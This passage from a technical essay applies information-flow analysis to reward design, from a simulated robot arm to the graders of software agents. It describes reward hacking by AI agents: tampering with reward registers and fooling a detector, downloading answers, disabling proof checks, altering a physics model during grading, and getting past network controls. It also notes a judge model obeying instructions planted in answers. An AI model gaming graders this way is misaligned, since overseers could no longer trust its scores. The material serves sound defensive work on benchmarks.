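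The forward pass is still useful for ruling variables out. If the analysis is sound and a variable in the read set is missing from W, the policy can't tamper with it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to make a similar list, of the variables an agent can have an incentive to control. That list would also be long in a simulator where the arm can push nearly anything.

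### Labelling the route as well as the origin

The label `action` treats two very different events as the same. Suppose the gripper is touching the block, which lies 0.4 metres from the marker, and the marker is at the bin:

| Event | Block's distance from the bin | Block's distance from the marker | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting state | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 |
| the arm moves the block to the marker | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
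| the arm moves the marker to the block | 0.4 m | 0 | 1.0 |

(Two solid objects can't quite coincide, so the last two rewards would be slightly below 1.) The designer wants the second row and not the third. To distinguish them, the label has to record the route, meaning the objects the action's influence passed through. The routes here are action → arm → block → reward and action → arm → marker → reward. The designer endorses the first, and the tool reports every other route it finds.

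The number of full routes grows quickly with the number of objects, because objects can push one another. With ten movable objects, the arm's influence can reach any one of them by 986,410 routes, even if no route passes through the same object twice. A tracker can instead keep only the last link, which is the object that pushed the one in question. MuJoCo's contact list gives the two shapes in each contact, so recording these links takes little extra code.

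The last link can matter even when the reward reads the right variable. In FetchPush, a standard task in which an arm pushes a block to a target, one version of the reward is the negative distance between the block and the target, according to the Farama Foundation. A 2018 GitHub issue about an early version reportedly describes an arm that learned to move the table instead of the block. If the block moves with the table, `block_pos` changes just as it would if the arm had pushed the block. A contact log wouldn't be enough to tell these cases apart, because the block touches the table in both, so the auditor also has to check whether the table moved.

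A cheaper test doesn't track routes at all. It adapts a definition called delimited release, which Sabelfeld and Sands discuss. The programmer lists the expressions that the program may reveal, known as escape hatches. The program passes if any two starting states that differ only in their secrets, and give the same values for those expressions, also produce the same public output. For a reward, let E(s) be what the designer wants to reward in state s. The condition is then

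for all states s and s′: if E(s) = E(s′), then R(s) = R(s′)

If E is the block's distance from the bin, the first and third rows of the table break the condition, because E is 0.4 metres in both but the rewards are 0.6 and 1.0. The auditor can look for such pairs with the perturbation test by moving everything except the block.

### What, where, when and who

Endorsement is the integrity counterpart of declassification, the deliberate release of secret data. Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what the program releases, where in the system it does so, when it does so, and who controls the release. They suggest that the same four dimensions apply to endorsement. Each dimension reveals a different fault in a reward function.

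"What" concerns which part of the information the designer accepts. The robot's designer may accept the block's position but not its orientation, or its distance from the bin but not its height.

"Where" covers both the path through the system and the place in the code. One of Sabelfeld and Sands's examples is a rule that untrusted data becomes trusted only by following a particular path. The robot's designer would use such a rule to endorse the arm moving the block. The place in the code matters because an endorsement can hide more than the designer intended. Under delimited release, an annotation in a branch that never runs can permit a leak elsewhere in the program, a fault that Sabelfeld and Sands call occlusion. Similarly, if the designer endorses `block_pos` by name because of the distance term, and a colleague later adds a term that rewards lifting the block, the old endorsement would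 also cover the new term. It is safer to attach each endorsement to one line of code and one path through the system.

A "when" condition allows trust only after some event. For example, a program may trust a message only after verifying its digital signature, and a reward might count a delivery only after the block has come to rest.

The "who" question is whether the untrusted party can influence the decision to trust. Sabelfeld and Sands suggest a notion of robust endorsement, in which low-integrity data does not influence that decision. A check that the marker is still beside the bin meets this condition if the arm can't move the bin. If the arm can move the bin, it can push both the marker and the bin to the block and still pass the check.

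Sabelfeld and Sands leave out "why" because the reason for a release depends on the application and is part of the design process. The same is true of rewards, so no tool can infer from the code that the arm should move the block and leave the marker alone.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) leaves the environment as it is and changes the training objective instead. It compares the agent's action with a baseline action and counts only the part of the effect that travels along chosen paths. All other variables keep the values they would have had under the baseline action. For the marker, the program could simulate a second run in which the arm does nothing from the start of the episode, then take `marker_pos` from that run and `block_pos` from the real one. Pushing the marker would then leave the reward at 0.6. The method would suit a marker that is supposed to move,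 such as one on a conveyor belt, where a fixed coordinate would be wrong. But it roughly doubles the physics computation, and a constant works just as well for a stationary marker.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a test platform, built at DeepMind, in which the agent can physically disturb its own reward. Simulated environments normally deliver the reward through a channel the agent can't touch. In REALab, a program called the feedback provider computes the reward and stores it in a register made of two blocks in the same 3D world as the agent. The register's value is the difference between the blocks' x positions, and the agent learns from that value, even if it has moved the blocks.

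To write a value, the provider moves one of the blocks, called the offset block. It places this block relative to where the other one, the base block, originally stood. Reading uses the base block's current position. Suppose the provider writes a reward of 1 each time:

| Event | Base block | Offset block | Value read |
|---|---|---|---|
| the provider writes 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the agent pushes the offset block | 0 | 6 | 6 |
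| the provider writes 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the agent drags the base block | −5 | 1 | 6 |
| the provider writes 1 | −5 | 1 | 6 |

Moving the offset block corrupts the reward until the next write, while moving the base block corrupts it permanently. The robot arm's distance term is an unintentional register of the same kind. It stores a number as the distance between two movable objects, and the marker corresponds to the base block.

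In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents on Unlock Door, a REALab task. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. They counted an episode as tampering if the value read ever differed from the value written by more than 10.

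| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| standard learning from the register | 78% | 1.0 |
| the same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| standard learning from the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

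The standard agent went straight to the register, carried its blocks to new places and ignored the apples. The agent in the third row gained nothing from tampering, so its 6 percent is roughly how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from a failure to keep the register working, and recommend comparing both corruption and task performance with those of a baseline agent. They also note that accidents are more likely when the register is close to things the agent has to handle. The same risk applies to the robot's marker, which sits at the bin, where the arm has to go.

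The second row shows how a repair that adds a check can fail. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on examples of tampering, and it detected every episode with tampering by a standard agent it hadn't seen. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode whenever that estimate passed 50 percent. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46 percent of episodes. The check broke the rule for robust endorsement because the agent could influence what the detector saw.

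The last four rows use approval instead of reward. A supervisor scores how good an action is, taking its later consequences into account, and the agent maximises only the immediate score. This removes the incentive to set up future tampering, but an agent that happens to pass a register still gains by throwing it. Decoupling deals with that case by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one action, asks the supervisor about the other, called the query, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

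The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount c to the feedback whatever the query k is. On average, that amount then contributes

E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0

to the policy's adjustment. The expectation splits in two because the executed action, which determines c, is independent of the query. The second factor is zero for the same reason as in the earlier sum, where the probabilities add up to 1. Many realistic kinds of tampering don't fit the assumption. Overwriting every score with a constant, for example, would leave nothing to learn from. The supervisor in these experiments was also a network trained on the true rewards, which a designer with an unsolved task wouldn't have.

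Decoupling does not change the taint labels. The agent's actions still reach the register, and the register still reaches the learning algorithm, so a forward pass would report the same flow for the first and last rows of the table. An auditor who finds such a flow also has to look at the learning algorithm before deciding how serious the flow is.

### Counters

A counter can be wrong even if every object involved is the right one. The designer endorses the route from arm to block to `deliveries`, and a single delivery along it is what the task requires. If the arm can push the block in and pull it out again every 20 steps while keeping hold of it, a 1,000-step episode contains 50 deliveries. The bonuses come to 500, compared with 10 for a single delivery. Discounting doesn't cure this. With γ = 0.99, and counting from the first bonus, the repeated bonuses are worth

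10 / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 55

Sabelfeld and Sands describe a similar gap in a confidentiality policy that lets a shop reveal at most four digits of a credit-card number per purchase, for its logs. The policy doesn't limit the total number of digits revealed, so an attacker who can choose the digits can ask for different ones at each purchase and learn the whole number without breaking the rule.

Flow analysis finds `deliveries` but not the cycle. To find the cycle, the auditor has to reason about the rule that increments the counter. Four questions cover most of what the auditor needs to check.

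A backward slice from the `deliveries` counter finds every line that writes to it. Here there is only one, which increments the counter when `inside and not sim.was_inside` is true.

**Can the event be undone and repeated?** After a delivery, `was_inside` is true and the condition is false. The condition becomes true again if the block leaves the bin for one step and comes back, and nothing in the code prevents that. The auditor can draw this as two states, outside and inside, and add up the bonuses around the loop between them. Going in adds 10 and coming out subtracts nothing, so each loop gains 10. To test whether the arm can physically retrieve the block, the auditor can start the simulator with the block in the bin and train a policy to remove it.

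The loop may also be much shorter than 20 steps. If the gripper moves the block back and forth across the boundary that `bin_contains` uses, the count can go up every second step. That would give 500 deliveries in an episode, worth 5,000 points.

**Does the count survive a reset?** The reward compares two stored numbers, so the result depends on which of them `reset` sets to zero:

| Set to zero by `reset` | What happens at the gripper's first touch in the next episode |
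|---|---|
| both counts | no bonus, and a block dropped into the bin just before the reset never earns one |
| neither | a bonus only if the last episode ended with a drop that the function hadn't yet rewarded |
| only `last_deliveries` | a bonus for nothing, once there has been any delivery |
| only `deliveries` | no bonus, and the stored count falls to match |

The third row would add 10 points to nearly every episode. Since the bonus comes at the first touch, training would credit it to touching the block.

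This reward function writes to the counter `last_deliveries`, so calling it twice in a step with a new delivery returns two different values. If a logging function calls it first when the block is 0.2 metres from the marker, the log shows 10.8 and the learning algorithm receives 0.8.

### Games with a score to farm

OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), an early effort to train agents on large numbers of commercial games, reports many games in which the agent farmed rewards instead of completing the mission. In Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, the characters got stuck in endless loops because they could collect points quickly that way. The reward function reads only the current and previous scores, so an auditor could not have inferred the loops from its read set.

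The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Asking the second question about counters would have exposed this flaw, although here the game itself undoes the event by putting the targets back.

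DeepMind (2020) explains the circling as a fault in reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) warn of the same thing in robot soccer, where an extra reward for getting the ball can pile up until it outweighs the reward for scoring. There is a known cure. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this sort to added rewards that don't come from a potential, a function Φ that gives each state a number. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ should be, in the notation of Wiewiora (2003),

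F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n steps, each term cancels part of the next one, and the discounted total is

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹F(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Only the first and last states matter, so the policy gains nothing by going in circles. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term never changes which policy is best. They also proved that no other kind of added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the environment.

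This guarantee limits how well potential-based shaping can fix a reward based on a counter. Suppose the designer replaced the delivery bonus with a potential of 10 inside the bin and 0 outside. Entering would add 9.9, each further step inside would subtract 0.1, and leaving would subtract 10. The loop would be worth exactly zero after discounting, but the arm would also have no incentive to deliver the block, because the term can't change which policy is best. A potential can guide the arm towards the bin, but the reward for delivery has to come from something else. The same objection applies to DeepMind's account of CoastRunners. By OpenAI's description, the score was the only reward, with no separate reward for finishing, so a potential-based version would have left the boat with no incentive to race.

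The delivery bonus needs a limit on how often the policy can collect it. A flag that allows one bonus per episode would work, but the policy couldn't observe it. With the block back on the table, the camera image looks the same whether or not the policy has already earned the bonus. Ending the episode at the first delivery limits the bonus without a hidden flag.

### The completed audit of the robot arm

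The original reward also ranks behaviours in the wrong order, which is easy to miss in a list of reads. Suppose the gripper is touching the block 0.4 metres from the marker. A policy that carries the block to the bin in 50 steps and releases it there earns about 40 from the distance term and 10 for the delivery, then nothing for the rest of the episode. A policy that holds the block still for all 1,000 steps earns 600. A policy that first pulls the marker to the block and then holds still earns nearly 1,000.

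| Variable | How found | Can the policy observe it? | What changes it | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `contact_flag` | branch rule or access log | often, in the image | the gripper touching or releasing the block | fault: letting go of a distant block raises the reward to 0, and the check delays the bonus | remove |
| `block_pos` | assignment rule | approximately | the arm moving the block, or moving whatever the block rests on | endorse the first route only | keep, and fix the table in place |
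| `marker_pos` | assignment rule | approximately | the arm pushing the marker | fault: raises r from 0.6 to 1.0 with the block still on the table | replace with the bin's fixed coordinates |
| `deliveries` | branch rule or access log | no | the block entering the bin, any number of times | fault: 500 points for 50 repeats | test the block's position, and end the episode at the first delivery |
| `last_deliveries` | branch rule or access log | no | the reward function, while the gripper touches the block | fault: the result depends on earlier calls and on `reset` | remove |

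A designer who wants people watching the simulation to see the target can mark it with a shape that nothing collides with. In the pushing task from Dexsuite, a set of robot manipulation tasks, the goal is a fixed, non-colliding sphere.

The corrected function receives two snapshots, taken before and after the step:

```python
BIN_POS = np.array([0.80, 0.00, 0.05])    # centre of the bin, which cannot move
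BIN_HALF = np.array([0.10, 0.10, 0.05])   # half its inner length, width and height
GAMMA = 0.99                              # must equal the learning algorithm's discount

def in_bin(pos):
    return bool(np.all(np.abs(pos - BIN_POS) < BIN_HALF))

def potential(pos):
    return 0.0 if in_bin(pos) else -distance(pos, BIN_POS)

def reward(before, now):
    r = GAMMA * potential(now.block_pos) - potential(before.block_pos)
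    delivered = in_bin(now.block_pos)
    if delivered:
        r = r + 10.0
    return r, delivered                   # the episode terminates when delivered is true
```

The read set now contains one variable at two moments, `before.block_pos` and `now.block_pos`, and the termination flag depends only on the second. The function writes nothing to the simulator, so a logging function can call it repeatedly without changing the simulator's state.

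A block that lies still 0.4 metres from the bin earns 0.004 per step because of the discount in the potential term. This may look like another fault in the logs, but the discounted total never exceeds 0.4, however long the block lies there, and a policy that delivers the block receives that 0.4 as well. If it delivers on the fiftieth step, the bonus adds 10 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 6.1, for a total of 6.5. The potentials from successive steps no longer cancel exactly if the learning algorithm's discount differs from `GAMMA`, so both values should come from the same setting.

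The arm could also move the block in ways the designer may not have thought of. It could throw the block into the bin, or press it against the outside of the bin so hard that it passes through the simulated wall. Both would earn the full bonus and produce the same labels as a careful delivery. The auditor can find such cases by watching recordings of the trained policy's successful episodes, and the designer then has to decide which to accept.

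## Tracking influence on the graders of software agents

A software agent is a language model that runs commands, edits files and uses other programs on a computer. Researchers train and test such agents on tasks like repairing a bug or sorting out billing records. Each task includes instructions, starting files and a grader, the program that computes the reward. The grader usually runs tests or a scoring script on whatever the agent leaves behind. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer for the programs inside it.

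The audit asks the same questions as before, but about files, processes and network resources instead of simulator variables:

| | Robot arm | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward reads | `block_pos`, `marker_pos` and three others | submitted files, test reports, the grader's settings |
| Privileged state | the block's exact position | expected answers and hidden tests |
| What the agent can change by an unintended route | the marker | test files, installed tools, the file that stores the score |
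| What carries over from earlier | `last_deliveries` | cached files and logs from previous runs |

Labelling only the variables inside the scoring script would miss much of what the score depends on, because the script may start a compiler, a package installer and a test program, each of which reads its own files. A software agent is also better than a robot arm at finding faults, because it can read code and work out how to change its score. The arm has to knock into the marker by chance before training can reinforce the behaviour.

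### Four labels and six sinks

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, track influence along the whole path from the task's files to the score. They divide every run into the same phases: setup, the agent's work, handoff, grading, collection of the reward, and release of logs or feedback. For each task, BenchShield builds a graph whose nodes are resources and components, such as a file, a network service or the grader. An edge is an operation that one node can perform on another, such as reading it or changing it. Four labels travel along the edges:

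- **Agent control** marks whatever the agent can write or decide.
- **Protected information** marks expected answers, hidden tests and anything else the agent shouldn't see.
- **Failure state** marks crashes, timeouts and malformed output.
- **Stale state** marks what an earlier run left behind.

The labels accumulate much as they do in ordinary code, but each path also has a history of the phases and boundaries it has crossed. The history is needed because the same permission can be harmless or serious depending on when it applies. A change the agent makes to a test file while it is working may decide the run's score, but a change made after grading has ended can't affect it.

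BenchShield has a fixed set of sinks, which a task's author can't redefine:

| Sink | BenchShield reports a path if |
|---|---|
| observation | protected information reaches the agent |
| authority | agent control reaches files or settings that belong to the grader |
| handoff | agent control reaches the grader's input without the required handoff |
| provenance | the program that collects the reward reads it from a source outside the grader's control |
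| failure handling | a failure turns into an accepted result |
| release and reset | protected information or stale state reaches released logs, feedback or a later run |

The agent has to influence the grade, just as the arm has to move the block. The author therefore endorses one route by declaring a handoff, usually a named file that the agent must produce. The declaration does not clean the file's contents, so a file containing executable code or leaked answers keeps its labels until a rule for extracting or sanitising the contents removes them.

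Zheng and colleagues add a seventh question about whether passing the grader means what the task's designers intended it to mean. This can't be determined from labels, and BenchShield records it as a question for a reviewer.

BenchShield specifies the lifecycle in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and checks it with a program that explores every state of the model. Safe configurations must never reach a bad state, and at least one honest route to a solution must remain open. Without the second condition, a design that blocked every agent from submitting anything would count as safe. The check covers only the model. BenchShield assumes that the operating system and container software enforce the model's permissions in a real container.

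### From a label to a finding

One published example comes from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The agent receives noisy billing records and must group those that belong to the same customer. The grader compares these groups with the correct ones, which are not among the files meant for the agent. However, a public code repository contains a copy, and the task allows network access.

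A short file called a task binding connects these resources to the lifecycle:

| Resource | Role in the binding | Starting label |
|---|---|---|
| billing records | the agent may read them | none |
| correct groups in the grader's files | for the grader only | protected information |
| published copy of the correct groups | reachable over the network, but forbidden | protected information |
| the agent's file of groups | declared handoff | agent control |

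The analysis then runs as follows:

1. The package allows network access during the agent's work, so the graph has an edge from the published copy to the agent.
2. The label "protected information" travels along this edge and reaches the agent. This is the observation sink, so BenchShield reports an exposed path.
3. The agent can write what it has learned into its file of groups, so the label travels on into that file.
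4. The file crosses the declared handoff and the grader compares it with the correct groups. The file has the right name and format, and the score comes from the grader itself, so no other sink raises an alarm.
5. The binding contains a question for a reviewer: did the agent work out the groups from the records, or copy them?

The finding is a leak of protected information over the network, and the reviewer's question remains open. Inspecting the final file alone could not answer it, because correct groups look the same wherever they came from.

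The label "agent control" leads to a different finding in a task about formal proofs. The agent submits changes to source code, and the grader rebuilds the project from scratch and checks the proof. One agent's changes turned off part of the check the grader relied on, and the agent received full marks for an invalid proof. Agent control reached the grader's configuration through the declared handoff, so the finding involves authority and handoff. Provenance isn't at issue because the real grader still produced the score. A rule against that one setting would fix only this exploit. Zheng and colleagues argue for limiting what the handoff can contain.

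### Paths that exist and paths that a run used

Two agents received full marks on the billing task. One wrote a program that matched the records, and the other downloaded the answers and converted them to the required format. The static finding is the same for both because they had the same task package. The finding is a good reason to repair the task, but not to accuse either agent.

To distinguish the runs, BenchShield also records events as they happen: what became visible to the agent, what the agent changed, what crossed the handoff, what the grader ran on, where the reward came from, and what the system released afterwards. These records show which of the possible routes a run took. Each run receives one of four verdicts:

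| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Checked | the required evidence is present and satisfies the checks |
| VectorExposed | a path exists, but nothing shows that the agent used it |
| AgentViolation | the agent used a forbidden path or tried to |
| Inconclusive | evidence is missing or contradictory, or an event is of an unknown kind |

A failed attempt counts as a violation. In the proof task, for instance, the agent also tried to edit some stored build files, but the edit never reached the grader. Such an attempt matters when judging the agent's behaviour, but it may not affect whether the score is genuine.

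### How much the static analysis finds

Zheng and colleagues started from more than 31,000 public runs on Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench (which tests how well agents use written skills) and ClawsBench (which simulates office software). Three people reviewed each of 456 runs, and the final labels show reward hacking in 314 of them, or 69 percent. That figure doesn't measure how often agents cheat, because only runs with complete records were eligible and some of the exploits were deliberately elicited.

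The 314 runs contain 419 separate exploits. The median first attempt came 60 percent of the way through the run and the median first success at 76 percent, so agents typically did legitimate work first. Many exploits combined several faults. Of the 110 that entered through one link and affected the outcome through another, 106 involved two different kinds of fault. The most common combination, with 24 cases, began with control over trusted files and ended with a reward from an untrusted source. A tool that checks each boundary separately would find the individual faults in such an exploit but miss how they connect.

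For comparison, they used BenchJack, an auditing agent that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built to find flaws in benchmarks. Both tools examined the same packages five times with the same language model. The table gives the share of known exploits, or of their links, that each tool found:

| | SkillsBench | ClawsBench | Terminal-Bench 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
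| BenchShield, full chain, five runs combined | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| BenchShield, full chain, average single run | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| BenchJack, full chain, five runs combined | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| BenchShield, same channel, five runs combined | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| BenchJack, same channel, five runs combined | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

"Full chain" means that the tool found every link of a known exploit. The "same channel" figures, which require the right file or service, are lower, so a link can apparently count toward "full chain" even if the tool identifies the wrong one. On Terminal-Bench 3, a single run of BenchShield identifies the right channel only 29 percent of the time. An auditor reading its report would often learn that answers can leak to the agent, but not where.

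The results vary from run to run because language models help to build the graph. Some facts are hard to find by parsing, such as that a setup file contains an answer or that grading code treats a crash as a success. BenchShield uses language models to read the package and add labels and edges for such facts. The models can't delete anything the parser found, so their errors can't hide a flow that it has already established. They can still cause false alarms or miss a flow that the parser didn't find. One run costs about $2 per task, so repeating the analysis five times costs about $10 per task.

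A more serious gap is that Zheng and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the static analysis. A tool that reported every kind of violation on every task would apparently have perfect full-chain recall. BenchShield reports more kinds per task than BenchJack, which could explain some of the difference in recall. Indiscriminate reporting helps less when a tool must also name the right channel, and BenchShield is still ahead by that measure, though its lead is smaller on ClawsBench. To settle the question, someone would have to test a sample of the reported paths to see whether an agent could really use them.

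The comparison also favours BenchShield in other ways. BenchJack's findings had to fit BenchShield's categories, and BenchJack ran without its stage for building and testing exploits. Only faults visible in the package were supposed to count. The 12 ClawsBench tasks are all variants of one family of environments, so success on them is weak evidence of success across varied environments. On the other hand, Hao Wang and Dawn Song worked on both BenchJack and BenchShield, so the comparison was not made by rivals.

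### How well the run-time records identify cheating

For the run-time test, Zheng and colleagues chose 60 tasks on which the static analysis couldn't attribute the exploit to the agent. They tried to set up three runs of each: the task's own reference solution, a live agent with guidance towards an honest solution, and a replay of a recorded exploit. Of the 180 runs, 36 were impossible because of limitations in the task packages. The other 144 gave these verdicts:

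| Kind of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference solution | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| honest agent, exposed path | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| recorded exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs (87.5 percent), and 121 of those verdicts (96 percent) were correct. If the 18 inconclusive runs count as failures, accuracy falls to 84 percent. No exploit received the verdict "Checked", which matters most to anyone who wants to publish only trustworthy scores.

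The three false accusations matter more if the verdicts lead to penalties. They make up 7.5 percent of the 40 honest runs with an exposed path and a definite verdict. If 1 run in 100 were an exploit, every task had an exposed path and every run got a verdict, then out of 10,000 runs BenchShield would correctly flag about 96 exploits and wrongly flag about 740 honest runs. Only about one accusation in nine would be right. This estimate is rough because it rests on three errors, but it shows that 96 percent accuracy on a test with many exploits doesn't carry over to ordinary use.

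A language model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the final score was much less accurate, at 36 percent. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65 percent of exploits and flagged 62.5 percent of honest runs. Reversing its answers would have made it more accurate, which suggests that the sample contained many misleading cases. The sample was also separate and had only 40 runs, so the gap between 36 and 96 percent isn't an exact measure of what the extra records contribute. They plausibly still help a good deal, because a transcript doesn't show which files the grader received or where the collected reward came from.

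The part of the verdict that needs no language model takes less than two minutes. Using language models to interpret unclear evidence raises the cost to between $5 and $10 per run.

### Influence that the package or the event log misses

One exploit in the corpus involved a physics simulator. The agent had to write a program that generates walking, jumping and running motions for a two-legged robot, and the grader checked the motions against the robot's physics. The submitted program also altered the robot's physical model when the grader ran it, so that almost any motion would pass.

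The record of the agent's actions shows nothing wrong, because the agent only edited files it was allowed to edit. The submitted program changed the model later, during grading, while running in a process that belonged to the grader. BenchShield's event log attributes each write to the process that performed it, so even a complete log of file writes would have attributed this change to the grader. BenchShield identified the exploit through a language model that read the submitted program and its edit history. A tracker that labeled the program "agent control" and kept the label during grading could in principle have caught the write as well.

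In another case, the influence passed through a sandbox management service that appears in no task file. An agent without permission to write to the output folder found that the service would write there for it. The grader later rejected the result, so the agent gained nothing. The static analysis had found that the agent might influence the output folder, but it could not have found the service by reading the package. Any benchmark that uses the same sandbox settings has the same weakness, and its designers wouldn't learn of it from their own files.

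*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for material related to their tasks, and they used flaws in a service they were permitted to reach. A graph that treated this service as a single permitted destination would not have shown what could be reached through it.

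### Scanning the grader's code for known faults

A project that lacks the resources for a full analysis can search the grader's code for patterns that have caused trouble before. BenchJack includes several such tools, including a set of Semgrep rules, a checker for the files that define containers, and a program that maps trust boundaries from the code's syntax. For example, a simple rule can list every call to `eval` so that someone can check whether the agent supplies the string.

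Wang and colleagues use these tools to help BenchJack's language model rather than replace it, because fixed rules miss many faults of logic. In one of their two examples, a language model that judges answers may follow instructions contained in an answer. In the other, a grader may check something easier than the task, or not count a crash as a failure. Neither fault has a characteristic piece of code that a rule could search for.

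BenchJack's final stage is the equivalent of the perturbation test. It builds an agent that goes through the benchmark's official entry point and tries to get the highest score without doing the tasks. If the agent succeeds, the benchmark has a flaw. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got nearly full marks on nine of them.

Fixing one exploit often left others available. After one round of repairs, the original exploits rarely worked, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10 percent on those four, and two reached zero within three rounds. The other benchmarks had deeper faults that require a redesign, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment.

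The checklist also includes a test that takes almost no effort, which is to run an agent that submits empty answers. This agent should get no points, so the grader is faulty on any task where it does. The test is equivalent to measuring the reward the robot arm gets for doing nothing.

### Generated rewards that read too little

CUA-Gym, which Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, describe, applies code checks to a large set of training tasks. The tasks are for agents that operate ordinary applications from screenshots. One language model builds the starting state and a correct final state for each task, and another writes the reward function without seeing the scripts that built them. The separation is meant to stop the reward from merely re-checking how the correct state came about. A scan of the reward code then rejects six patterns:

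| Pattern | What the affected part of the reward reads |
|---|---|
| sets a "verified" flag to true without computing anything | nothing |
| sets a flag to a constant, then awards points because of the flag | nothing |
| returns a fixed score for success without inspecting the environment | nothing |
| awards points after a comment that claims a check the code doesn't make | nothing |
| awards points only because a file exists | whether the file exists, not what it contains |
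| starts an external program | unknown, since the code is elsewhere |

The first four rows describe the same kind of fault as Ant's `healthy_reward`, which should have depended on the robot's health but did not. A taint analysis that tracked branches could detect these faults without a list of patterns, because the awarded points would have no label from the environment. It would also catch a constant reward written in a form that the scan doesn't recognise. To catch a grader that checks only whether a file exists, the auditor would need to compare what the grader reads with what it should read.

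CUA-Gym also runs each reward function and requires a score of 0 on the starting state and 1 on the correct final state. A constant reward would fail this test even if the scan missed it. A reward that checked only whether a file existed would pass the test if the correct solution created that file, so the scan and the test catch different faults.

Later filters still found many problems in tasks that had passed both checks. A vote among several language models rejected about 3,100 tasks, and trial runs with a capable agent led to the removal of another 1,278. Together, these filters removed about 12 percent of the tasks that reached them, leaving 32,112. Some of the removed tasks had reward faults, while others had unclear instructions or were too easy or impossible. The trial runs were necessary because some of these faults show up only when an agent attempts the task.

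Another fault is that CUA-Gym's rewards inspect only the final state of the environment, so a careful edit gets the same score as a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. Even a sound analysis of reads would not fix this. The designer would have to record information about the intermediate steps before any reward could depend on it.

Faults of both kinds also occur in other training projects. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training groups of cooperating agents in 147 environments and lists five kinds of reward hack. Two are flows of protected information: leaked reference answers and solutions that the agent can recover from the environment. The other three are lookup tables, constant answers that earn points, and delegation in tasks that require building something from scratch. These can all arrive through the declared handoff, so a flow analysis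 might report nothing forbidden.

### Moving the grader out of the agent's reach

Designers can also remove paths instead of tracking them. Zheng and colleagues went through the 419 exploits and asked which ones each common security measure, used alone, would have made impossible. They then counted the task packages whose known exploits would all have disappeared:

| Measure | Share of exposed packages that it fixes |
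|---|---|
| run the grader in a separate environment | 82 to 95% for observation, authority, handoff and provenance |
| hide the grader's files until grading | most of the same effect for observation |
| give the agent an account with few permissions | about half for observation and authority |
| make the task's files read-only | a third for authority |
| restrict calls to the operating system | 2% |
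| block outbound network access | 2% |

Blocking the network does so little because most exploits in the corpus were local, although it would have stopped the agent that downloaded the billing answers. None of the measures helped with failure handling or with tests that don't check what the designer intended. Isolation controls access to the grader, but a grader that counts a timeout as a pass will do so in any environment. The designer has to make it treat crashes, timeouts and unreadable output as failures.

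These percentages come from past exploits, and an agent that found one route closed might have looked for another. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested this directly by having language models attack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They measured the share of successful attacks in the original environments, after automatic separation of the grader, and after further repairs:

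| Attacking model | What it knew | Original | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | no hints | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no hints | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | the grader's code | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | the grader's code | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |

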